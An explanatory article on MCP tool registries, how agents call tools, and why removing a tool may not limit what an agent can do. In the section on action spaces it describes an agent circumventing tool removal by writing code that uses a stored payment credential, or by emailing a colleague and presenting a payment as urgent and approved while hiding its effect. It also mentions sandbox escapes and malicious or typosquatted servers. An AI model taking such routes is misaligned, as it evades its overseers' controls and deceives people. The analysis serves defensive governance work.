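# Tool registries and what AI agents can reach

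## How an agent gets its tools and calls them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and act on the results. A tool is a function with a name, a description and defined inputs. The agent uses it to read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank account. A tool registry is a searchable catalogue of tools, or of the programs that supply them, with data on who publishes each one and how to connect to it. Some registries, such as the official MCP Registry, are open to everyone, and others serve a single company. Because agents act by calling tools, a registry seems like a natural place to limit what they can do. Whether it can do so depends on what happens between the listing of a tool and an agent's use of it, for example to make a payment.

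A language model only produces output, mostly text. A separate program, the host application, runs the model, gives it a list of tools and carries out its calls. The *Architecture Overview* for ToolRegistry, a software library for agent developers, divides the process into three steps: the developer describes the available functions to the model, the model picks a function and fills in its arguments, and the application runs the function and returns the result. Developers know this as function calling or tool calling.

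A firm might give its accounts clerk an invoice assistant with four tools. `read_mail` opens messages in the accounts mailbox, `search_invoices` looks up entries in the firm's invoice database, `send_mail` sends email from the firm's address, and `create_payment` orders a transfer from the firm's bank account. Some versions have a fifth tool, `run_code`, which runs any program the model writes. The mail system, the invoice database and the payment system are endpoints, meaning services that receive a call and carry it out.

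### What a tool definition contains

The model has no direct contact with the payment system. It works from a definition, a short piece of structured text, which for `create_payment` could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_payment",
  "description": "Pay a supplier's invoice from the firm's account",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
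      "payee_account": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros" }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "payee_account", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The model uses the name to identify the tool when calling it. The description explains the tool's purpose to the model in ordinary prose. The input schema specifies the tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. In this example, the tool requires two pieces of text and a number. A definition can also include a display title, icons, an output schema and "annotations", which describe how the tool behaves. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

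None of these fields is a credential or grants permission. The schema above accepts any account number and any amount, and it does not include the clerk's spending limit.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice that a supplier, Brandt, sent this week. The assistant calls `read_mail` and finds the message, then calls `search_invoices` and gets back invoice 4417 for €1,240 with Brandt's account number. The payment then runs as follows.

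1. The host application places the four tool definitions in the model's input, along with the clerk's request and the results of the two earlier calls.
2. The model writes a call. This is structured text again: the name `create_payment` and a value for each of the three arguments.
3. The host application intercepts that text, works out which connection the tool belongs to and sends the call there. It may first show the arguments to the clerk and wait for a yes.
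4. The receiving side tests whether the arguments fit the schema, and the payment system decides whether to carry out the call, given the credential that came with it. This last test is the endpoint check.
5. If the call passes, the payment system orders the transfer and returns a result, perhaps a payment number.
6. The host application adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes either another call, such as a `send_mail` to tell Brandt that the money is on its way, or a final answer to the clerk.

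The Model Context Protocol distinguishes two kinds of failed tool call. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named an unknown tool, and a model can rarely fix that. A tool execution error comes back as a result that explains the problem, for example that a departure date must be in the future. Host applications should pass this result to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again.

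The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, publishes a small money-transfer program that shows the order of these tests. Every call first goes through a gateway, a program between agents and endpoints that passes on, changes, refuses or records calls. A server library then checks the arguments against the published schema before the ledger runs. If the arguments don't match the schema, the agent's software corrects them in response to the error, without involving the ledger.

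### Hosts, clients and servers

For some time, every pairing of an AI application with an outside service needed its own connector. According to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* in the Japanese trade publication @IT, *n* models and *m* services need *n* × *m* connectors, whereas a shared standard brings the number closer to *n* + *m*. With ten models and twenty services, that means about thirty connectors instead of two hundred.

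The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the standard that caught on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. By then, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to a Linux Foundation figure that @IT cites. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release of version 2026-07-28, which is still current, and reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

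MCP has three parts: the host, the client and the server. A server is a program that offers one or more tools. The host is the application that connects to servers, and it creates a separate client to communicate with each one. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor, which creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when it then connects to a server for local files.

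A client mainly uses two messages, `tools/list` to ask its server for tool definitions and `tools/call` to call a tool. The host merges the definitions from all connected servers into a single list for the model. This list can change during a conversation, because a server can notify the client that its tools have changed, and the host then fetches the new definitions. A host with very many servers may load definitions only as the work requires them and leave the rest out of the model's input.

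An MCP server and an endpoint may be the same program, but often the server translates the MCP call into a request in the endpoint's own format and sends it on. In that case, the MCP server and the bank's system behind it could each check Brandt's payment.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host. The payment server therefore receives an invoice number, an account number and an amount, but not the email that prompted the payment. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol also keeps no session linking one call to the next, so each request carries its own protocol version and client details. A server that needs to connect two calls, for example to keep a shopping basket open, has to provide an identifier that the model passes back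 as an ordinary argument.

### Local and remote servers

A local MCP server is a program on the user's machine. The host application starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the basic text channels between programs on one computer. A local server typically has one client. A remote server runs on somebody else's platform, communicates over HTTP like a website, and typically has many clients. Remote connections support the usual web credentials, such as tokens, which a client sends with each call to show what it is allowed to do.

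Local servers came first. Jaiswal (2026) writes in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol's designers originally had in mind one AI application talking to one server process on the same computer. Hugging Face's *MCP Key Concepts and Architecture* describes local servers as suited to development and single users, and remote servers as suited to teams and production.

The invoice assistant uses both local and remote servers. Its mail provider runs a remote server that offers `read_mail` and `send_mail`, and its payment provider runs another that offers `create_payment`. The firm's own programmers wrote the server for `search_invoices`, which runs on the clerk's computer. If the assistant has `run_code`, the server for that tool runs there too. "Local" refers only to where the server program runs. The `search_invoices` server is local, but it sends its queries across the firm's network to a database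 in another building.

### Listed, approved, shown, allowed

The word "registry" has different meanings at different stages of this process. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects and found that "registry-oriented" tool systems dominate. Such a registry is a table inside the program where developers enter the functions that the model can call. The Model Context Protocol documentation uses the word in nearly the same way, for the merged list of tools that a host compiles from its servers. In the agent program Moltis, the internal table also records an audience for every tool, according to its *tool registry* page. "Trusted" tools are for the authenticated owner and authorised operators, while "public" tools are also eligible for untrusted sources, such as automatic messages from other websites, if the owner configures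 that. "Registry" can also mean a public catalogue that people search for tools they do not yet have.

Someone told that a tool is "in the registry" may think that a catalogue lists it, that the firm has vetted it, that the agent has it, or that the agent may use it without restriction. Each of these depends on a separate decision.

| Decision | What it settles | When it falls | `create_payment` as an example |
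|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Whether a catalogue carries an entry for the tool or its server | Before any agent runs | The payment provider publishes its server in a public registry |
| Approval | Whether an organisation lets its host applications use the server or tool | Before the host application connects | The firm's IT department puts the server on its approved list |
| Showing | Whether the definition goes on one agent's tool list in one session | When the host application assembles the list, before the model writes a call | The accounts clerk's assistant gets the tool and the sales team's assistant does not |
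| Allowing | Whether this call, with these arguments, goes ahead | After the model has written the call, before the endpoint executes it | The payment system accepts €1,240 for Brandt and refuses €124,000 |

These decisions are independent of one another. The firm has approved its home-made `search_invoices` server, and the assistant uses it every day, although no public registry lists it. Public registries also list many servers that the firm has never looked at.

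Approval can be a written list or part of the login system. An extension to the protocol, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets an organisation set up access to MCP servers centrally through its identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, employees then find the servers already connected when they first sign in. An agent may still not get every tool on a connected server.

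Both the server and the host affect which tools the agent is shown. The server may first shorten its response to `tools/list` according to the credential on the request, so that a client whose token permits only reading receives only the tools for reading. The host then draws up the final list. A token's scopes are the kinds of action it permits. If the clerk's token for the mail server lacked the scope for sending, `send_mail` might never reach the model, even though the firm had approved the server that offers it.

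A single call may need permission from several parties in turn. The clerk may see a confirmation prompt in the host application; the Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. A gateway may block the call on its way to the server, and since July 2026 it can read the tool's name from a header without opening the message. The specification requires access controls at the server. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's tool rights from its action rights, and places control over both at the moment of action.

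A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input from the user. The host application collects the answer, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gave two uses for this: confirming the cost of a new project before the tool creates it, and confirming a query that would delete data.

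## What an agent can do with the tools it is given

The tool list determines which calls an agent can write, but not what the agent can bring about with them. For example, the clerk's assistant can always write a `send_mail` call, but the consequences depend on who reads the message and what they do next.

An agent's declared action space is the set of all calls it can make to the tools on its tool list. For a tool list *T*, this set *D*(*T*) contains every pair (*t*, *x*) in which *t* is a tool on the list and *x* is a set of arguments that fits the tool's schema. Two `create_payment` calls to Brandt's account, one for €1,240 and one for €1,241, are separate members of the set. Anyone who has the tool definitions can work out this set without running the agent.

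The effective action space *E*(*T*, *c*) is the set of all changes outside the model that an agent can bring about with a finite sequence of calls from *D*(*T*). Here *c* stands for the agent's credentials, its network access and the help it gets from others. No document lists the changes in this set. The set can grow while the tool list stays the same, for instance if a colleague saves a password in a folder that the agent can read. Some declared calls add nothing to the set. For example, a payment of €124,000 fits the schema, but the payment system refuses it.

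*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes three ways to give ChatGPT access to a user's Google Drive files. The user can enable a dedicated Google Drive tool, a browser tool with the Google login details, or a code execution tool with access tokens. The three tool lists look quite different, but each setup gives access to the same files. An administrator who removes only the Google Drive tool may therefore leave the files accessible.

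### Removing the payment tool

Removing a tool always shrinks the declared action space, because every call to that tool disappears from it. If the circumstances stay the same, the effective action space cannot grow. It shrinks only if the removed tool was necessary for some change, meaning that every sequence of calls that produced the change included a call to that tool. Otherwise, the agent can still make all the same changes, but through fewer sequences of calls.

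Whether removing a tool reduces what an agent can do depends on how finely one describes the changes the agent can make. A transfer through `create_payment` leaves a different log entry from a transfer by other means, so if log entries count, removing any tool takes away some change the agent could make. The firm mainly wants to know whether money can leave its account, so this section examines that change.

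Suppose the assistant does not have `run_code`, and the IT department takes `create_payment` off the assistant's list, leaving `read_mail`, `search_invoices` and `send_mail`. The first two only return information, and the third only sends messages. No sequence of these calls sends an order to the payment system, so the assistant can no longer make a transfer by itself. But it can still email a colleague in accounts and ask for €1,240 to go to Brandt. The transfer therefore stays in the effective action space as long as somebody in the firm will pay when asked by email.

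Suppose the assistant also has `run_code`, and the credential for the payment system is still in a settings file on the clerk's computer, where `run_code` runs. The model can write a program that reads the credential and sends the payment system the same order that `create_payment` would have sent. The order has a valid credential and passes the endpoint check, so the firm's bank account is as exposed as it was before `create_payment` was removed.

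| Assistant's tools | Payment credential within reach of `run_code` | Can €1,240 still go to Brandt? |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | Not applicable | Yes, through `create_payment` |
| `create_payment` removed | Not applicable | Only if a person or another program pays on request |
| `create_payment` removed, `run_code` present | Yes | Yes, through a program that the model writes |
| `create_payment` removed, `run_code` present | No | Only on request, or if the assistant obtains another credential |

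The route through `run_code` works only if the program can read the credential, the computer has a network connection to the payment system, and the payment system still accepts the credential. The firm can close the route by removing any one of these conditions, without changing the tool list. An IT department that removes a payment tool will often cancel its credential as well. Cancelling the credential changes the circumstances *c*, and in this example it does more to prevent payments than removing the tool does.

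Removing the `create_payment` tool may even weaken supervision. When the clerk has to confirm a `create_payment` call, the host application can show an amount and an account number. For a `run_code` call, it shows a program, and a clerk with no programming training may approve it without knowing that it makes a payment.

### Counting sequences

The number of possible call sequences rises quickly with the number of tools. An agent that makes *k* calls with *n* tools has *n*<sup>*k*</sup> possible sequences if it may use a tool more than once. Ten tools give 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 sequences of five calls, and an eleventh tool raises the figure to 11<sup>5</sup> = 161,051. These figures count only which tools are called, and the arguments multiply them further. If `create_payment` accepts every amount from one cent to €10,000, a single call to a single payee has a million variants.

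There are too many possible sequences for anyone to review them all in advance, but their number doesn't measure risk. An eleventh tool adds 61,051 sequences whether it is a pocket calculator, which lets the agent change nothing new in the outside world, or `run_code` with access to a payment credential, which gives the agent use of the bank account. Most sequences are also pointless, such as five identical invoice searches. It is more useful to ask what new changes a tool makes possible. The answer has to account for combinations, since several calls that are each harmless and permitted can do damage together.

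Risk also depends on things other than tools. Stein separates an agent's action space from its autonomy, which is its ability to work without outside direction, and its goal complexity, which is its ability to break down and pursue high-level aims over a long period. The configuration determines the action space. With the same tools, a coding agent can ask its user before each step or carry out many steps from one prompt. Goal complexity depends on the underlying model and its memory, so agents with identical tool lists can also differ greatly in the aims they can pursue.

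### The argument "no tool, no action"

The argument for controlling agents through their tool lists is that an agent acts by calling tools, so it cannot do anything it has no tool for. Stated in full, the argument requires five premises.

1. A language model only produces output, and the output changes nothing until a program or a person acts on it.
2. The host application acts on the output only by carrying out calls to tools on the tool list.
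3. Each tool produces only the kind of change that its definition describes.
4. No person and no other agent makes the change at the agent's request.
5. The agent cannot add a tool to its own list, or cause somebody else to add one.

It follows that if no definition on the list covers a given change, the agent cannot bring that change about.

The first premise describes how language models work. The second is a requirement on the host application that a competent developer can meet. These two premises are nearly enough for an agent with no tools, because it can influence the people who read its output but cannot act directly. Stein similarly argues that agents whose tools only help them reason can deceive their users if something goes wrong with them, but cannot act themselves.

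Past accidents support this limited version of the argument. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. He traces these incidents to tools for irreversible actions, such as executing code and modifying databases. An agent that could only read the database would not have deleted it. On Stein's account, the available tools determine whether the underlying model's tendency to misbehave turns into harmful action.

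The firm's IT department relies on a stronger version when it removes `create_payment` and concludes that the assistant can no longer pay anyone. That conclusion also depends on the other three premises, each of which can be false.

### General-purpose tools

A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment. Stein's examples include a tool that searches for tickets on Ticketmaster and one that sends cryptocurrency through Coinbase, a trading platform. A general-purpose tool gives an agent access to an unconstrained environment. Desktop Commander, an MCP server, lets an agent run commands on a computer and read and write files anywhere on it. Browsers and code interpreters are also general-purpose tools.

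A narrow tool can still be dangerous. The Coinbase tool can lose a great deal of money in one irreversible call, but its definition gives a fair idea of what can go wrong. A definition of `run_code` could read "Run a program and return its output", which is accurate but covers almost anything a computer can do. One can say that the third premise fails for such a tool, because its definition does not describe the change it produces. One can also say that the premise holds, because the definition covers every program. The argument is then valid but rules out almost nothing, since the list contains a tool for nearly every change.

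A model may not find the roundabout route, or may fail when it tries it. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) tested agents that could search a large collection of task-specific tools. Three of the models, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5-mini, often fell back on command-line tools and then failed. So models do use general-purpose tools when specific ones are available, but they don't always succeed with them. Because all three models date from 2025, their failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A firm that relies on its agent failing in this way has to recheck that assumption with every new model.

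General-purpose tools also make it harder to set rules for individual tools. Stein notes that a cryptocurrency transfer tool has a clear use and a clear risk, whereas a browser tool can download a file the user needs or a piece of malware. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users permit or block narrow tools in a settings file and requires them to review potentially risky general-purpose tools, such as those that fetch data from websites. Stein expects this review to become laborious as general-purpose tools spread. Future systems could instead tie permissions to the context of each call, and developers or regulators could require a human to authenticate actions such as large transfers.

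### People and other agents who act on request

The fourth premise was in doubt before MCP existed. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed that developers prevent agents from taking certain actions at all, such as controlling weapons. The model's developer, the company that builds the agent, or the user could impose such a limit. Each limit also makes the agent somewhat less useful, which the paper weighs against the gain in safety.

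The same section of the paper explains why hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as agents improve. To achieve its goal, an agent may try to get the forbidden action done another way, especially if it was not trained to follow the restriction. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email could persuade someone outside the conversation to take the action, while hiding the likely effect from its user. The invoice assistant could email the colleague in accounts and present a payment as urgent and already approved.

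A person who receives the agent's request can still refuse it, whereas a payment system will process a request that carries a valid credential. The colleague may phone the clerk or notice that the account number is new. How far the fourth premise fails therefore depends on the habits of the people who receive the agent's messages. Another agent may offer less protection than a person. If a second assistant in the firm has `create_payment` and treats messages from the first as instructions, the first can pay suppliers without having the tool itself.

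Shavit and colleagues suggested a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, and strong network controls that let an agent interact with the outside world only through monitored channels. They doubted that the sandboxes of the time could hold highly capable agents, and they left open how a developer could test a sandbox without risking the agent's escape. They wrote this when, in their words, GPT-4 could "only complete a limited range of real-world tasks". In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached outside systems that were not part of the test.

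### Agents that write new tools

An agent that can write and run programs can also write tools, but these do not necessarily extend what it can do. If the invoice assistant uses `run_code` to write a payment program and saves it as `pay_supplier`, the new program runs on the same computer, with the same credentials and network connection, so it can do only what `run_code` could already do. The agent can now make payments in fewer steps and perhaps more reliably, but its effective action space is the same.

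Agents' reach grows if a tool that one of them wrote runs with more access than its author had. A programmer at the firm might find `pay_supplier` useful, install it on a server and give it a credential that the agent never had. Another agent at the firm, with no code interpreter, might then receive the tool on its list. In both cases somebody other than the agent that wrote the tool made the decisive change, which is why the fifth premise also rules out tools that others add at the agent's instigation.

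Agents already help write a large share of public tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance within the first month of development in 28% of public MCP servers, which hold 36% of the tools. Among new servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. These figures reflect developers using coding agents, not agents building tools for themselves.

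To find the assisted servers, Stein searched each project's public record on GitHub, a site where developers share code. He counted a server if its record credited a coding agent as co-author, contained a configuration file for such an agent, included a contribution from an agent's account, or mentioned an agent by name. This method misses developers who copy code from a chat window. As a check, Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85, only 24 of which the search of project records had caught. The true share of assisted servers is therefore probably higher than the figures suggest, although some developers may write the code alone and have a chatbot write the documentation. Searching for agents by name can also count servers wrongly, because some agents' names are ordinary words.

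Stein thinks cheaper development may add more tools to public catalogues, but that developers may publish fewer if agents become able to make reliable tools on the spot for a single task. In that case, a count of public tools would become a less and less accurate measure of what agents can do.

### What developers publish and what they download

How much the tool list restricts agents in practice depends on the mix of tools they have. Stein's study, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the largest attempt yet to measure that mix. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, from the protocol's release in November 2024 to February 2026.

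Most of the servers came from GitHub, where Stein searched for projects that had at least one star (a kind of bookmark from other users) and contained the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, documentation or tags. About 2,400 came from Smithery, a public registry Stein chose for its size and open interface. The official MCP Registry was about a tenth of Smithery's size in February 2026. The first search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were not working servers, and kept only those whose documentation clearly defined their tools.

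Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into categories from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, nobody had attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools before CAISI held a workshop with about 140 experts. The taxonomy was meant to provide a shared vocabulary that developers could use to explain to other firms what an agent's tools can and cannot do, and that outside researchers could use to report flaws in a particular category of tool.

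Stein's version divides tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data. Reasoning tools plan, analyse or manage the agent's memory. Action tools change something outside the agent, and they include tools for logging in, operating a computer, running code, using other software, controlling physical devices, and contacting people or other agents. Stein classified each tool separately on this scale. The second scale, narrow or general purpose, applies to whole servers, so all tools on one server share the same label on that scale.

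| Type of tool | On the invoice assistant | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | `read_mail`, `search_invoices` | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | None | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | `send_mail`, `create_payment`, `run_code` | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow-purpose | All except `run_code` | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General-purpose | `run_code` | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Half of all published tools only read data, but nearly two thirds of downloads are of tools that take actions. The gap is wider for general-purpose tools, which make up one in seven published tools but almost half of downloads. On average, a general-purpose tool gets about five times as many downloads as a narrow one. Counting the entries in a catalogue therefore gives a misleading picture of what agents can use.

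Over the sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Their share of published servers stayed close to a fifth throughout, so the increase came from what people chose to install. Much of it was due to software that operates a web browser, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Servers that can act made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads, whereas 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow. Action tools are therefore disproportionately general-purpose, the kind whose definitions give the least information about what an agent will change.

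The total supply of tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, while server downloads increased from 80,000 to 14 million. About two thirds of the tools are for software development and other IT work, and servers mainly for such work account for 90% of downloads. Half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States.

Stein also estimated the stakes of the work that action tools support, using a US Department of Labor survey of how strongly employees say their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of the scale, such as systems administration. Where tools exist for high-stakes occupations, they tend to cover the less critical tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Finance has more action tools than the general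 pattern would predict. The number of public servers that can execute payments, with tools such as `create_payment`, rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because someone can install a server that no agent ever calls. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, which came from the two main sites for JavaScript and Python packages. These figures leave out remote servers, which need no installation, and copies that companies keep on their own systems. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The calculation also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. IT tools made up about 80% of use in Smithery's usage counts, which include remote servers, compared with 90% in the download figures, so the download figures probably overrepresent use by programmers.

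A few popular servers also dominate the results. On the JavaScript site, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so the shares would change noticeably if the model had put one or two of them in the wrong category.

The labels for direct impact are more reliable than those for narrow versus general purpose. Stein had people with advanced degrees in machine learning label samples of 100 items without seeing the model's answers. On direct impact they agreed with the model 81% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.7. On narrow versus general purpose they agreed 72% of the time, and kappa was only 0.3. That distinction is harder to draw because some tools, such as one that reads any website and returns only the text, have features of both. The evidence for the rise of action tools is therefore stronger than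 the evidence for the exact share of general-purpose tools.

Neither scale records credentials or network access. The CAISI categories group a sandboxed code interpreter with unrestricted code execution, although the first may reach nothing and the second may reach the whole company network. Stein's figures describe the tools on offer, which is close to the declared action space of agents in general. They cover only public tools, and Stein calls them a lower bound on the actions available. They omit what agents do with a browser or a command line.

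### A short tool list in front of thousands of programs

Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans, shows how far the two action spaces can differ within one system. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the platform contains. Its MCP server offers 87 operations, including `resolve_dataset`, which checks whether a dataset and its accompanying files are usable. The next layer has 177 specifications, some for what the server exposes and some for whole analyses. A broader registry holds 2,089 entries that describe tools, their parameters and the data they accept. The programs that do the calculations are about 196 Python tools and about 2,100 wrappers, which are short pieces of code that start established brain-imaging programs from the command line.

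According to the paper, the platform's "action space is larger than the MCP surface". A reviewer who read only the 87 definitions would see operations for searching, planning and checking, but would learn little about the roughly 2,300 programs behind them.

In its standard configuration, the MCP server returns a recipe for an analysis, and an outside coding agent, command line or scheduling system runs it. The ability to compute therefore comes from general-purpose tools outside the 87 operations. Separate settings restrict which folders a program may use, whether it has network access and how long it may run. An allowlist determines which registered tools the model can retrieve, and it is narrower for researchers' everyday sessions than for testing.

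The operations prevent the model from inventing a registry entry, overriding a decision that a dataset is unfit for an analysis, or having a scientific claim accepted without a review. These rules determine which results count as valid on the platform, but they do not guarantee that every calculation goes through the platform's own tools.

In the developers' benchmark, seven models worked on 60 tasks with the same general-purpose tools, once with Brain Researcher and once without its registry, knowledge graph and rules. They chose a correct first step in 93.6% of cases with the platform and 23.3% without it. The judges gave credit for any workable route to the required capability, so a model could score without using the platform's own tools. The comparison removes all three components at once, so it can't isolate the registry's contribution, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reference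 answers may share vocabulary with the registry. Still, much of the gain seems to come from better choices among routes the models could have taken without the platform.

In one of the platform's own studies, on brain connectivity in schizophrenia, a general-purpose coding agent took over part of the analysis after a server fault. The hypothesis predicted a difference in a particular direction, but the agent counted every statistically significant difference as support, regardless of direction. As a result, almost all the comparisons appeared to support the hypothesis. The automated review missed the error, and a human reviewer found it by inspecting the code and the results. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons favoured the hypothesis. The developers then added a check on the direction of results and a warning that appears whenever the work falls back to a general-purpose agent.

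## Why public registries are built to help people find tools

Brain Researcher's developers run a registry for a single platform, and they decide which of its tools the models can retrieve. The official MCP Registry serves anyone who wants to publish or find an MCP server. Its maintainers check who is publishing an entry but do not assess whether the server is safe or who should use it. They leave that to the sites that host the code, other catalogues and the people who install servers.

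### From scattered lists to one catalogue

Before this registry existed, developers building host applications had to piece together a list of servers from many places. According to Socket's *Official MCP Metaregistry*, they extracted details from the introductory pages of software projects or copied lists that volunteers kept. They duplicated each other's work, the data varied in quality, and some servers were missing.

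In February 2025, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, who created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked two other teams to help build a shared catalogue. One team ran PulseMCP, an existing directory of MCP servers, and the other developed Goose, an agent program from the payments company Block. Developers from GitHub and Anthropic joined later, and the registry launched as a preview in September 2025.

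The founders of the official MCP Registry wanted other registries to draw on it. InfoQ's *Introducing MCP Registry* (2025) quotes their goal of "many downstream registries." A subregistry takes its entries from another registry and selects, rates or adds to them. The Model Context Protocol project expects host applications to use subregistries, such as a marketplace for a particular code editor, and advises against connecting these applications directly to the official registry.

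The registry is still a preview more than a year after its launch, and its documentation warns that the maintainers may reset the data. In October 2025 they froze the API, the interface through which other programs read the registry, at version 0.1. *MCP Registry* (2025), the project description on pkg.go.dev, presents the freeze as a trial period before a finished version 1. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* still listed version 1's release as an idea without a target date.

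It is unclear how many entries the registry holds. *The State of MCP Registries*, by the security company SafeDep, reports 64.7 million server entries for only 1,691 distinct code packages. SafeDep blames developers whose automated systems publish the same server repeatedly. The total is hard to believe because it implies about 38,000 entries per package, and because Stein put the registry at a tenth of Smithery's size in February 2026. Duplicates may well be common, but this count is poor evidence of how many there are.

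### Publishing a server

The registry stores descriptions of servers, and their code is hosted elsewhere. Suppose the payment provider from the invoice example also offers its server as a package that customers run themselves. It could publish the package on npm, the main public site for JavaScript code, and then list it in the registry as follows.

1. The provider's developer adds a line to the package with the name that the server will have in the registry, and uploads the package to npm.
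2. The developer writes a file called `server.json`, which describes the server and where to find it.
3. With a small program called `mcp-publisher`, the developer proves control of a GitHub account or an internet domain.
4. The registry checks that the server's name matches the proven account or domain and also matches the line in the package. It then stores the file and makes it public.

Without the line that identifies the version of the format, the file could look like this:

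```json
{
  "name": "com.example/payments",
  "title": "Example Payments",
  "description": "Pay supplier invoices from a business account",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "@example/payments-mcp",
      "version": "1.0.0",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first part of the name is the provider's domain written backwards. The description can have at most 100 characters. The `packages` field gives the location of the code, and `stdio` marks the package as a local server.

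The file does not mention `create_payment` or its arguments. SafeDep reproduces its own server's full record, which contains a description, links, icons, a version number and instructions for starting the program, but no tool definitions. A host application can work out the command that starts the server from such a record, but it has to connect to the server before it learns what calls an agent could make.

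For a remote server, the developer gives an address instead of a package. The registry accepts only servers that the public can install or reach, so the firm could not list its own `search_invoices` server there. Model Context Protocol recommends that organisations keep such servers in a private registry.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, publishers cannot change the record of a published version and must submit a new version instead. They also cannot currently delete their entries.

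### What the identity check proves

A developer who logs in with the GitHub account `alice` can publish only under names that begin with `io.github.alice`. To publish under an organisation's name, the developer has to be one of its owners on GitHub. Model Context Protocol explains that ordinary members could otherwise overwrite the organisation's entries. To publish under a name based on a domain, such as `com.example`, the developer must prove control of the domain by adding a code to its public settings or placing a file on its website.

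The stranger can still register a name that users will mistake for a familiar one. SafeDep warns that the login rules do not prevent this practice, called typosquatting. Package names cause the same confusion. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes two packages called `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, published when Slack had no official MCP server. A user could not have known from the installation command that both were unofficial.

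The line in the package shows that somebody able to edit the package agreed to the link with the registry entry. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* sets out similar checks for Python packages and for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Before version 1.7.9 of the registry software, the registry skipped the check on a container image and accepted the entry if the site that held the image refused the registry's request because it had received too many. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that a publisher could then claim somebody else's image. OSV rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.5 out of 10.

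Remote servers get a weaker check, because there is no package to inspect. Model Context Protocol's *Remote Servers* states that the registry verifies the publisher's name but not whether the publisher controls the server's address. Anyone with a GitHub account could publish an entry that points to the payment provider's genuine server. The holder of a respectable domain could also publish an entry that points to a server on an unrelated domain. Several entries can share one address, but this does not mean that the address's owner endorses them.

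None of these checks covers what the code does. Errico and colleagues point out that the registry admits servers without a code review, a security audit or a malware scan. In September 2025, an update to an unofficial server for the email service Postmark made it send a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an attacker. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week, and many users ran whatever version was newest. An identity check cannot catch such an update if it comes from the account that published the earlier versions. The operator of a remote server can also change the program without changing the registry entry, because the entry holds only an address.

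The checks also don't establish whether a particular agent should have the tools. The registry requires no login and returns the same record to everyone, whether they are setting up an assistant for an accounts clerk or for the sales team.

### What the maintainers remove and keep

Model Context Protocol calls the registry's data "deliberately unopinionated". The maintainers add no ratings or recommendations, and subregistries can supply both. The moderation policy follows the same approach. According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers remove four kinds of entry:

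- illegal content, which in the policy includes obscene material, copyright violations and hacking tools;
- malware, whatever the author's intentions;
- spam, such as one server under many names, or a server that only returns advertising;
- servers that do not work.

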